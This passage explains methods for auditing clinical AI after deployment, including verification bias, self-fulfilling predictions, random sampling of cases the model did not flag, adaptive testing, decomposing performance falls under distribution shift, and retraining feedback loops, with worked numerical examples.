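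Records of edits also don't show the errors that clinicians leave in the text. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced left it in. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), residents edited summaries drafted by either a physician or a language model. Senior physicians rated the edited AI drafts as containing somewhat more invented content than the edited physician drafts, though most of it was minor.

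### An audit of a language model from live records

An auditor can avoid relying on the original clinician's reaction by having other doctors review a sample of records. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The system is built into the electronic record of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya and advises clinicians on the patient in front of them.

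The panel found hallucinations in 50 records (3.4%), mostly drug names or abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. It judged the advice consistent with local guidelines in 1,455 records (99%) but found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). The advice departed from the guidelines in only 14 records, so a check against guidelines alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful recommendations.

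Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. An auditor who relied on clinicians' rejections to find bad advice would have found at most the other 48. In 917 records (62%), the clinician changed nothing after receiving the advice. That could mean the advice was poor, the notes were already good, or the clinician had no time. The system also did some good, because in 118 records the final notes no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first version.

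A review of this kind depends on what the clinician wrote down. If a clinician never recorded a symptom, neither the model nor the panel could take it into account.

The result also depends on the reviewers. *One note in three* (2026) used language models to review notes that three commercial scribes had drafted from recorded and scripted consultations. Changing the instructions, with the same reviewing model and evidence, raised the share of suspected errors that the reviewer confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under identical strict instructions, one family of models found errors in 27.8% of the sampled notes and another in 54.8%. If a hospital changes its reviewers or their instructions between two audits, it can't tell whether the error rate has changed.

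### Incident registers and recalls

Hospitals and manufacturers also report problems to public databases. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Ren, Zheng and colleagues studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. They searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and a collection of field safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers issue these notices when they correct a problem.

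| Where a report appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Both databases | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |
| Total | 903 | 43 (5%) |

Of the devices with a report, 27% were recalled, so a report was a useful warning. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in either database, so an auditor could not conclude that a device without a report was safe.

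Use problems, in which staff use a device in a way the manufacturer did not expect, affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices, more than any other category. Software problems affected more devices overall (38, against 31 with use problems) but slightly fewer of the recalled ones (11). After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with a reported use problem had 3.3 times the risk of recall, though the 95% interval is wide (0.97 to 10.7). A test like the fourth hospital's would not reveal use problems, because nobody treats patients according to its results.

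The 903 devices include scanners and implants, and many of the reports do not concern an algorithm. Some describe mechanical faults or overheating. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combined software with hardware.

A small number of reports does not mean a small number of errors either. The fifth hospital X-rays about 20,800 wrists a year. If 10% are broken and the program misses 10% of those, it misses about 208 fractures a year. Doctors might catch all but 30 of these. If 20 of those 30 patients return to the same hospital and staff look up the program's original output for five of them, they might file one report. For the other 15 returning patients, the missed fracture looks like an ordinary mistake by a doctor.

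The databases also don't record how often hospitals use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The search ended in August 2024 and included devices authorised that same month, which left little time for recalls of the newest devices, since the median recall came 458 days after authorisation. Ren and colleagues also searched by the names of devices and manufacturers, so they would have missed reports filed under other names.

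In *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024) found in preliminary searches that even clinical trials of medical AI often did not mention adverse events.

### When doctors check mostly the flagged patients

Later diagnoses are stronger evidence, but doctors look for disease mainly in patients they suspect of having it. If the program's flag raises that suspicion, doctors are less likely to find disease in the patients it fails to flag, so the program will appear to miss very little.

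Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The program flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. Doctors give a definitive test to every flagged patient but to only 10% of the unflagged patients.

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and tested | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, tested | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, not tested | 18 | 729 |

The hospital knows of 82 diseased patients, and the program flagged 80 of them, so its observed sensitivity is 98%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. This distortion, which statisticians call verification bias, also lowers the observed specificity. Of the 171 healthy patients who had the test, 81 had no flag, which gives a specificity of 47%, when the true figure is 90%.

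Weighting corrects both figures. Because doctors tested one in ten unflagged patients, each tested patient stands for ten:

- 2 × 10 = 20 missed patients, so sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%.
- 81 × 10 = 810 healthy patients without a flag, so specificity is 810/(810 + 90) = 90%.

This weighting works only if doctors test a random sample of the unflagged patients. In practice they test those with the worst symptoms. If they found 12 of the 20 missed patients this way, a weight of ten would count them as 120, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 40%.

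The weights then have to reflect the reasons for testing. Suppose doctors test half of the unflagged patients with persistent pain and 10% of those without it, and that each group contains 10 missed patients. They find five in the first group and one in the second. Multiplying the five by two and the one by ten gives 10 + 10 = 20, the correct total. To choose these weights, the hospital must record why it tested each patient. If doctors never test unflagged patients without persistent pain, no weight can recover the missed patients in that group.

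In the German screening study, the program tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal in the group screened with its help, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Those 20 were 1.2% of the group's 1,679 known cancers. The true share of cancers tagged as normal may be higher, because radiologists recalled only 1.2% of the women with a normal tag for further tests, compared with 9.2% of the others. Any cancers missed in women who weren't recalled would be found later, if at all.

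The tag may make radiologists less likely to find the program's misses. In the comparison group, where radiologists did not report in the program's viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the program had tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the group screened with its help. The difference is at the edge of what chance could produce. Radiologists also chose whether to use the viewer for each examination, and some chose it because they had already seen the normal tag. Eisemann and colleagues weighted their main comparisons to correct for these choices, but the figures here are unweighted. Still, an auditor should be wary of any estimate of missed disease that relies on people who saw that the program had tagged the case as normal.

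### When the alert changes the outcome

A flag from the wrist program doesn't affect the fracture, so a thorough search afterwards will still find it. Programs that predict future events are harder to judge, because a successful alert may prevent the event.

When doctors act on a program's predictions, deployment records can understate its accuracy. For example, a program might predict which patients will deteriorate in the next day. Without extra treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate. The program flags 80 of them, along with 90 who would have remained stable. Doctors treat every flagged patient and prevent half of the 80 events. The records then show 40 events among flagged patients and 20 among the rest, so apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% (40/60). The share of flags followed by an event falls from 47% to 24%, even though the predictions are as good as before and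 40 patients are better off. If treatment prevented all 80 events, apparent sensitivity would be zero.

These records alone are not enough to tell a successful program from a poor one. The counts would be identical at another hospital where only 60 patients were going to deteriorate, the program flagged 40 of them, and the treatment did nothing.

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that a model's performance appears to decline faster the more effectively the model improves care. They warn that refitting it to the new outcomes may not be the right response. A model retrained on the hospital's records could learn that signs of deterioration are fairly harmless, because patients with those signs received treatment, and might then stop flagging those patients. In machine learning, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced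 the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence what they predict.

The effect can also make a harmful program look accurate. Suppose a program predicts that certain patients with brain injuries will die, and doctors therefore withdraw treatment. The patients die, and the prediction looks correct in the records even for those who could have survived. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still discriminate well after deployment. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes.

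Calibration can therefore fall because staff prevent the predicted outcomes or because the model becomes less accurate. Patients with high scores from Kopanitsa's system A came to need intensive care less often than predicted, perhaps because staff acted on the alerts and prevented some admissions. But risk also rose among patients with low scores, which treatment of high-risk patients would not explain, so the model probably also became less accurate.

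One possible remedy is to look only at untreated patients. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, point out that most of these patients have low predicted risks, so their overall results are misleading. They show that an auditor can still draw valid conclusions by comparing untreated patients with similar predicted risks and characteristics. One way to justify this comparison is to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors left some patients untreated because they looked well, without recording it, the comparison will be wrong.

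### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The most reliable way to correct verification bias is to randomly select some unflagged patients and find out whether they have the disease. The hospital then knows how much weight to give each result because it set the probability of selecting each patient.

Scanning 100 unflagged patients is enough to tell the two hospitals with identical records apart, but misses are too rare for a sample of that size to detect a decline in sensitivity from 95% to 85%. At the first hospital, where 10 of the 730 unflagged wrists are fractured, the sample would usually include between zero and three of those fractures. Each sampled patient represents 7.3 unflagged patients, so the estimated sensitivity would range from 80% to 100%.

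The hospital can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 130 of the unflagged wrists have scores just below the operating point and contain eight of the ten fractures. Scanning 50 of these and 50 of the other 600, and weighting the results for the different sampling rates, reduces the typical error in the estimated number of missed fractures from about eight to about six. The gain is modest because each fracture found in the larger group still counts as twelve in the estimate. The hospital should still sample that group, because the program may give very low scores to fractures in a whole kind of patient, such as those in plaster.

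An audit can use MRI scans of the wrist, which are expensive but fairly harmless. Doctors can't take biopsies from women with normal mammograms just to audit a program, so an audit of breast screening has to wait for later diagnoses or use an additional reader. Checking a language model's advice may require examining the patient again. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate such a system at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria.

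### Choosing the next case as the audit proceeds

An auditor may need fewer cases to find a failure mode than to measure average performance. After two misses in elderly patients, she would naturally look at more elderly patients and stop once the pattern seems clear. Ordinary statistical tests are not valid when used this way, because someone who keeps checking the result and is free to stop at any point will eventually find a "significant" failure in a good program.

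*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that remains valid no matter how the auditor chooses the groups or when she stops. The test treats the audit as a series of bets. For the wrist program, a simple version could work as follows.

1. The auditor sets a standard, for example that the program should be right about at least 90% of cases in every group that makes up 5% or more of patients. She starts with one unit of imaginary money.
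2. She picks a group that she suspects, such as unflagged patients whose X-ray was taken soon after the fall. She selects one of them at random and orders an MRI scan.
3. She compares two explanations of the result, that the program is right 60% of the time in this group or 90% of the time. If the program was right, she multiplies her money by 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If it was wrong, she multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4.
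4. She repeats this with the same group or another one. If her money reaches 20, she concludes that the program has a failure mode.

If the program is right exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so she can't expect to gain. The chance that her money will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, the usual 5% significance level. But if the program is wrong about four of the first ten patients, she has 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22, and can stop.

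In some of their experiments, Zhou and colleagues reached a firm conclusion with as few as 20 cases. But because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, she can't use them to estimate the program's sensitivity, either overall or within a group. If she finds nothing, she may have suspected the wrong groups. Zhou and colleagues provide a second test for whether the auditor's strategy has failed to find a weakness, but that result is evidence that the program has no weakness only if the strategy would eventually find any that exists. A hospital could use this method to search for failure modes and a separate random sample to measure performance.

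### Withholding alerts

If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, no test can show that the event would otherwise have happened, however many patients the hospital checks. The hospital can learn what would have happened without the alert only from patients whose doctors did not see it.

The hospital could choose 10% of patients at random, run the program on them and hide the result. In the example of deteriorating patients, this group of 100 would include about 10 who deteriorate, and the program would flag eight of them. The estimated sensitivity would correctly be 80%, but with 10 events the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. Treatment would have prevented four of the eight flagged events. To base the estimate on 100 events, the hospital would have to withhold alerts from 1,000 patients and accept about 40 preventable events.

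Withholding alerts from some patients is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts help. Before then, patients without alerts receive the usual care, and a trial may be the fairest way to find out whether alerts help. Running the program silently before launch avoids the problem, but it can't reveal a decline that begins after staff start using the program.

AI Consult, the later version of the system in the Kenyan clinics, went through two such comparisons. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all, and independent physicians identified the errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool. The trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's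 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions, but the medical news site ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients.

That difference is not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with anything from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and the true uncertainty is larger because each clinician treated many patients. The trial therefore did not establish whether going without the tool harms patients.

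Hospitals can sometimes estimate the effect of alerts without withholding any, by comparing patients just above and just below the operating point. If the program flags scores above 0.5, patients with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but only those with 0.51 trigger an alert. A sudden drop in events just above 0.5 suggests that the alerts prevent some of them, and hospitals can use the size of the drop to correct the apparent sensitivity near that score. The comparison needs many patients with scores close to 0.5, and it does not measure the effect on patients with a score of 0.95, for whom treatment may work much better or not at all.

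## How comparing the datasets locates the cause of a failure

Once the fifth hospital has diagnoses for enough of its patients, it can compare the wrist program's performance on those patients with its performance on the earlier datasets. Each dataset differs from the one before it in only some respects, so the hospital can narrow down the cause of a failure by finding where performance first falls. For example, the training and internal validation images come from the same hospitals, so a new type of X-ray machine can't explain a fall between those two datasets.

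### Where performance first falls

Suppose three competing wrist programs have the following AUCs:

| | Training data | Internal validation data | Fourth hospital's test | Fifth hospital, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Program B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Program C | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Program A has memorised much of its training set. Only the company can fix this, for instance by using more varied images or stopping the training earlier.

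Program B does well only at the hospitals that supplied its data. It may rely on a shortcut such as the metal beads, or the fourth hospital may have different patients and machines. The company may also have tried so many versions on the validation images that 0.95 was not a fair estimate. Or the program may perform as well as before, and its score may have dropped only because the validation labels came from radiologists' reports while the fourth hospital's came from two specialists. The company can check this by asking the same specialists to re-read some validation images.

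Program C did well at a hospital that was not involved in its development, so a shortcut specific to the source hospitals is unlikely to explain the failure. The auditor should look at what is new in live use: images that arrive altered or incomplete, newer machines, patients whom the test excluded, and staff who use the program on the wrong patients. The figure of 0.80 may also be wrong if the patients doctors checked were mostly those the program had flagged.

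The auditor should compare sensitivity and specificity as well. If the AUC stays about the same but sensitivity falls, as happened when the hip fracture program moved to Stanford, the operating point is probably wrong.

When a program guides treatment, its AUC can rise because patients are doing worse, or fall because they are doing better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. Suppose the hospital used to give radiotherapy to all patients with a certain cancer and now gives it only to those whom the model expects to live longest. Nothing has changed for the patients who still get radiotherapy, so a higher AUC is a sign of harm, since it can only mean that the others die sooner than before. If a hospital used to treat no one and now treats patients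 at high risk of a heart attack, a lower AUC is a sign of benefit.

A flaw that all the datasets share, such as the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, causes no fall at any step.

### Splitting a fall into its parts

When performance falls at a new hospital, the patients may be harder to diagnose, or the program may do worse on the same kinds of patients. Take a fracture program at two hospitals, where the easy cases are displaced fractures and the hard ones are hairline cracks:

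| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases, share of all fractures | 80% | 50% |
| Hard cases, share of all fractures | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity on easy cases | 95% | 93% |
| Sensitivity on hard cases | 75% | 60% |
| Overall sensitivity | 91% | 76.5% |

Overall sensitivity is 14.5 points lower at the new hospital. To separate the causes of this fall, the auditor first applies the old sensitivities to the new mix of cases. The program would then detect 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85% of fractures. The change in mix therefore accounts for 6 points (from 91% to 85%), and lower sensitivity within the groups accounts for the other 8.5 (from 85% to 76.5%).

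The result differs if the auditor changes the sensitivities first. With the old mix and the new sensitivities, the program would detect 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 60% = 86.4%. Worse performance then accounts for 4.6 points and the change in mix for 9.9.

The two answers differ by 3.9 points because the share of hard cases rose by 30 percentage points while the gap in sensitivity between easy and hard cases widened by 13 points (from 20 to 33), and 0.3 × 13 = 3.9. This part of the fall exists only because both changes happened together, so no calculation can show which of them it belongs to.

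An auditor can still choose the order that fits the question. The new hospital can't change which fractures its patients have, so it will want to know how much it would gain if the program read each kind of fracture as well as it used to. It would gain 8.5 points. To recover the other 6, the company would have to make the program better than it ever was.

The split also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. Suppose half of the old hospital's hairline cracks were faint, and the program detected 60% of the faint ones and 90% of the rest, which gives the 75% in the table. If all the hairline cracks at the new hospital are faint, sensitivity on hairline cracks falls to 60%, even though the program detects each kind of crack as well as before. An auditor who groups all hairline cracks together would mistake this change in the mix for worse performance.

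Small samples are also a problem. If the new hospital has 50 fractures of each kind, the 8.5-point figure has a margin of error of almost 8 points, even if the old hospital's figures are exact.

For this calculation, the hospital needs only the company's sensitivity in each group and the share of fractures in each group, not any of the company's images. This is a good reason to ask for results by subgroup.

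### Methods for many variables

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) extends the calculation to any number of input variables, which is useful because patients differ in more than one way.

1. The auditor trains a second program to tell, from the inputs alone, whether a case comes from the old or the new hospital.
2. Cases that this program can't place with confidence are common at both hospitals. The auditor gives them more weight, so that the weighted cases from both hospitals have the same mix, called the shared distribution.
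3. The auditor calculates the model's average performance four times: on the old hospital's cases as they are, on the old cases with the weights, on the new cases with the weights, and on the new cases as they are.
4. The three differences between successive averages are the parts of the fall.

Cai and colleagues make the shared distribution proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of cases with inputs x at the old and the new hospital. In the fracture example, this gives about 68% easy and 32% hard cases. The four averages are 91%, 88.7%, 82.5% and 76.5%.

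The fall from 91% to 88.7% comes from more hard cases of a familiar kind, and the further fall to 82.5% comes from worse performance on the same kinds of cases. The rest of the fall comes from cases that are rare or absent at the old hospital. Both hospitals in the example have easy and hard cases, so the new hospital has no kind of case that the old one lacks, and Cai and colleagues concede that the line between familiar and rare cases can be somewhat arbitrary.

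Each part suggests a different remedy, as shown by models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. One model was 70% accurate in West Virginia but 61% accurate in Maryland, mostly because people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job. The missing variable was education, and adding it raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Another model had learned only from people aged 25 or under and did badly on older people, so it needed new data. A third model's training data included some older people, but too few, and giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

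The method needs cases with known answers from both places. From the old place, Cai and colleagues used cases that the model had not been trained on, because memorisation would otherwise look like a difference between the places. For the wrist company, the auditor therefore needs the 20,000 validation images or the images from an earlier test, rather than the 180,000 training images.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, deal with the problem of order by averaging the results over every possible order. This average is called a Shapley value, from a method in game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. In the fracture example, the average is (6 + 9.9)/2 = 7.95 points for the mix and (8.5 + 4.6)/2 = 6.55 points for worse performance. Averaging treats the causes evenly, but the result is no longer the amount the new hospital would gain from a repair.

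The method can separate more causes, such as changes in age, in vital signs among patients of the same age, and in death rates among patients with the same vital signs. It relies on strong assumptions. The auditor must know which variables influence which and have data on all of them, and the causes must be able to change independently. The old data must also include every kind of patient found in the new data, because weighting cannot make up for a kind that is missing.

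Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts death in intensive care. They trained the model on data from hospitals in the Midwest of the United States, from which they had removed older patients to make the regions differ more, and applied it to hospitals in the South. They attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the patients' ages. After they added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The result shows that the method can find a known cause, but not how often age explains such failures.

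Later methods do not require knowing how the variables influence each other. They first divide the fall in performance between changed inputs and a changed link between inputs and outcomes, then look for the variables responsible. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares this to how economists break down an income gap between two groups. The paper examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general but 53% for those with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Nearly every variable had a different average in the two groups, so comparing averages would not have shown which variables were responsible. The method singled out two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health. According to the hospital's clinicians, over 80% of its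 heart failure patients had used drugs or other substances at some point.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested another readmission model after moving it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, one that mainly serves patients with little money or insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. The number of emergency visits was the variable that best explained both the change in the inputs and the change in their link to outcomes. A variable that explains both changes may be defined differently in the two datasets, so the team checked how the hospitals produced it and found that they had extracted it from their records in different ways. After the team corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any group. An auditor who knew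 only the average fall might have retrained the model instead of correcting the data extraction.

Singh and colleagues' method can miss real changes. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each dataset, it detected a change in the link to outcomes in a small group only 56% of the time. It also keeps a variable on the list of possible explanations unless the data contradict it, so a hospital with few cases may get a long list.

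When a medical imaging program performs worse on new data, an auditor wants to know whether the scanner changed or the people supplying the correct answers did. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for separating these causes, using programs that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When the specialist who drew the correct outlines changed, the method attributed an average performance fall of 7.4% to the specialist and 1.6% to the images. When the hospital changed, it attributed 6.5% to the images and 2.6% to the outlines. On average, the method attributed most of the fall to the expected cause, but the results come from only 53 patients and vary so widely between comparisons that a single audit could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

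In practice, the causes may not be separable. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) points out that a change in clinical practice or in how staff code diagnoses can alter both the inputs and the definition of the outcome.

### Narrowing down the cause without diagnoses

A hospital that doesn't yet know its patients' diagnoses can still check whether the images or the prevalence of the disease has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares new images with a reference set of earlier ones. If the two sets differ, the method estimates the new prevalence from the program's scores and resamples the reference set to match. If the difference disappears, the cause is the change in prevalence. If it remains, something about the images or the patients has changed.

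The hospital has to compare the images as well as the model's scores. With 250 mammography examinations, a test on the scores detected a change of scanner 25% of the time, while most tests on image features detected it at least 80% of the time. On chest X-rays, testing the scores detected a change in the share of women less than 5% of the time.

Identifying which change has occurred matters because the wrong correction can do harm. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting the scores for a higher prevalence when the actual change is a new scanner can make calibration much worse. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example, in which researchers try to correct a sepsis model for differences between two hospitals' input data. The correction hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitors that would give different readings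 for the same patient.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) concludes that a change in the inputs does not reliably predict harm, a limitation that applies to any drift test.

### Which failures each dataset can reveal

In the table below, "suspected" means the dataset can give an auditor reason to look for the failure, "confirmed" means it can establish that the failure exists, and "missed" means the failure would normally not show up in it.

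| Failure | Training data or datasheet | Internal validation data | Previous test data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance on a rare group | Suspected, if the datasheet records the group | Confirmed for the source hospitals, if there are enough cases | Confirmed, if there are enough cases | Suspected; confirmed once enough diagnoses are known |
| Spurious correlation | Suspected; confirmed if the auditor can alter the images and rerun the program | Missed in overall results | Confirmed, if the auditor compares cases with and without the pattern | Suspected, if errors share a feature |
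| Wrong operating point | Missed | Missed, because the developer chose it on these data | Confirmed for the hospital tested | Suspected from the share flagged; confirmed with diagnoses |
| Broken data feed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the test used the live feed | Confirmed by comparing images taken with scores returned |
| Drift over time | Missed | Missed, but provides a baseline | Missed, but provides a baseline | Suspected from inputs and scores; confirmed with recent diagnoses |
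| Misuse | Missed | Missed | Missed | Suspected from overrides and incident reports; confirmed if logs show use outside the intended purpose |

Deployment data can contain signs of every failure in the table, but a spurious correlation and a rare group may look the same there. Either may appear as a cluster of missed fractures with no obvious explanation.

### Where each auditor should start

Liu and colleagues warn that staff who understand little about AI may blame every error on the algorithm. They want clinical auditors to separate errors caused by the input data or the users, which a hospital can prevent, from errors in the algorithm itself. Input and user errors are also usually the easiest to check for, so auditors should rule them out early.

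A developer who hears of missed fractures at the fifth hospital can first rerun some of the hospital's images on the developer's own computers. If the scores differ from those in the hospital's records, the fault is in the connection or the software installed there. If they match, the developer can compare results on the validation images, the fourth hospital's test cases and the fifth hospital's cases, overall and by subgroup. Only the developer can then search the training images for the cause or retrain the program with different random numbers. After a repair, the developer needs new test cases.

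A hospital that can only send images to the program and read the scores could work in this order:

1. Count the images taken and the scores returned, and check whether staff use the program on the intended patients.
2. Ask the company for its results by subgroup at the recommended operating point.
3. Run the program on local cases with known answers, including patients whom it did not flag.
4. Split any fall into a change in the mix and worse performance within groups.
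5. Alter some images, for example by making them darker or cropping them, and see how the scores change.
6. Send the company the results and a sample of the errors, and restrict the program's use in the meantime if patients are at risk.

Software can help alter the images. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a tool in which language models choose plausible changes for a given clinical setting and test them on a small set of images. They report that an audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under $0.50. For a skin cancer classifier intended for smartphone photographs, modest changes in brightness lowered sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Kuhn and Buettner then looked at the training images and found that most were well lit and centred. When they tested the classifier on photographs from elsewhere, its AUC fell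 by more than 15%.

Those photographs differed in framing and background as well as lighting, so the lighting's contribution to the fall is unknown. The tool's written report also needed checking, because it gave the miss rate for melanomas as one in three, when a sensitivity of 0.47 means the classifier would miss more than half. A hospital can use such a tool to find out quickly which real cases to collect.

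A regulator can compare reports from different hospitals. If only one hospital reports missed fractures, the cause is probably local. If the reports come from every hospital with a certain X-ray machine, the machine is the likely cause, and the regulator can warn the others that use it. If they come from everywhere, the program itself is probably at fault. The regulator can then require the company to run the unchanged program on cases from several hospitals, and inspect the training data if the results don't explain the failure. A hospital can't order such tests, and a company may learn of problems only from the customers who complain.

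### When a program learns from its own deployment data

These comparisons assume that the program stays the same and that its training cases are separate from the cases it is used on. Neither is true if the company regularly retrains the program on the fifth hospital's records. The same X-ray can then be deployment data for one version and training data for the next, and it can cause hidden leakage if a later test includes new records from the same patient.

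The labels also change, because the program has influenced them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wrists are broken and the program flags 90 of those. Of the 10 patients it misses, four come back and get the correct diagnosis, while the records for the other six still read "no fracture". In a test on these records, a version that flagged all 100 fractures would appear to raise six more false alarms. If the company trains the next version on these records, it trains that version to classify those six broken wrists as healthy.

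*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more dangerous loop. In its hypothetical example, doctors use a model to decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. They withhold it from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients go without ECMO and die, and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival. Even if ECMO improves, the records will contain no evidence that it could help them.

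Successful treatment causes the opposite error. A model retrained on outcomes that treatment has improved will underestimate the risk for untreated patients, as *Treatment use in prognostic model research* also explains. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest models that estimate the outcome under a stated treatment, but these need data from randomised trials or strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

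Experts disagree on how much errors grow in such loops. *MLHOps* (2023) warns that retraining can amplify errors and increase false positives. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested an extreme case in which each generation of a language model learned only from medical reports written by the previous one, and found that errors accumulated. Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. In this theory, a part of the answer that the model does not influence keeps retraining stable, even if that part is small. For wrists, this could be the fractures that surgeons or MRI scans confirm whether or not the program flags them. But a stable program could still be inaccurate and miss the same children's fractures in every version.

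Retraining can also make a program forget. Guan and colleagues describe how an update can reduce performance on rare conditions or groups that the program used to handle well. To detect this, the company has to keep the old version and run both versions on both old and new cases. The sensitivities might be:

| | Fourth hospital's test cases | New cases from the fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 80% |
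| Retrained version | 84% | 88% |

Retraining raised the program's sensitivity by eight points at the fifth hospital and lowered it by six on the kinds of cases in the earlier test. If the company reported only that sensitivity was 90% when the old version was tested and is 88% now, readers would think retraining had changed little. If the fourth hospital also uses the program, it should keep the old version.

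The new cases in this comparison must come from patients whose records the company never uses for training. The hospital can choose these patients at random and establish their diagnoses without relying on the program's flags. For all other cases, the hospital should record which version of the program was running, whether staff saw the output, how and when they reached the diagnosis, and which later versions were trained on the case. Without these records, a future auditor cannot tell which cases can still serve as an independent test.
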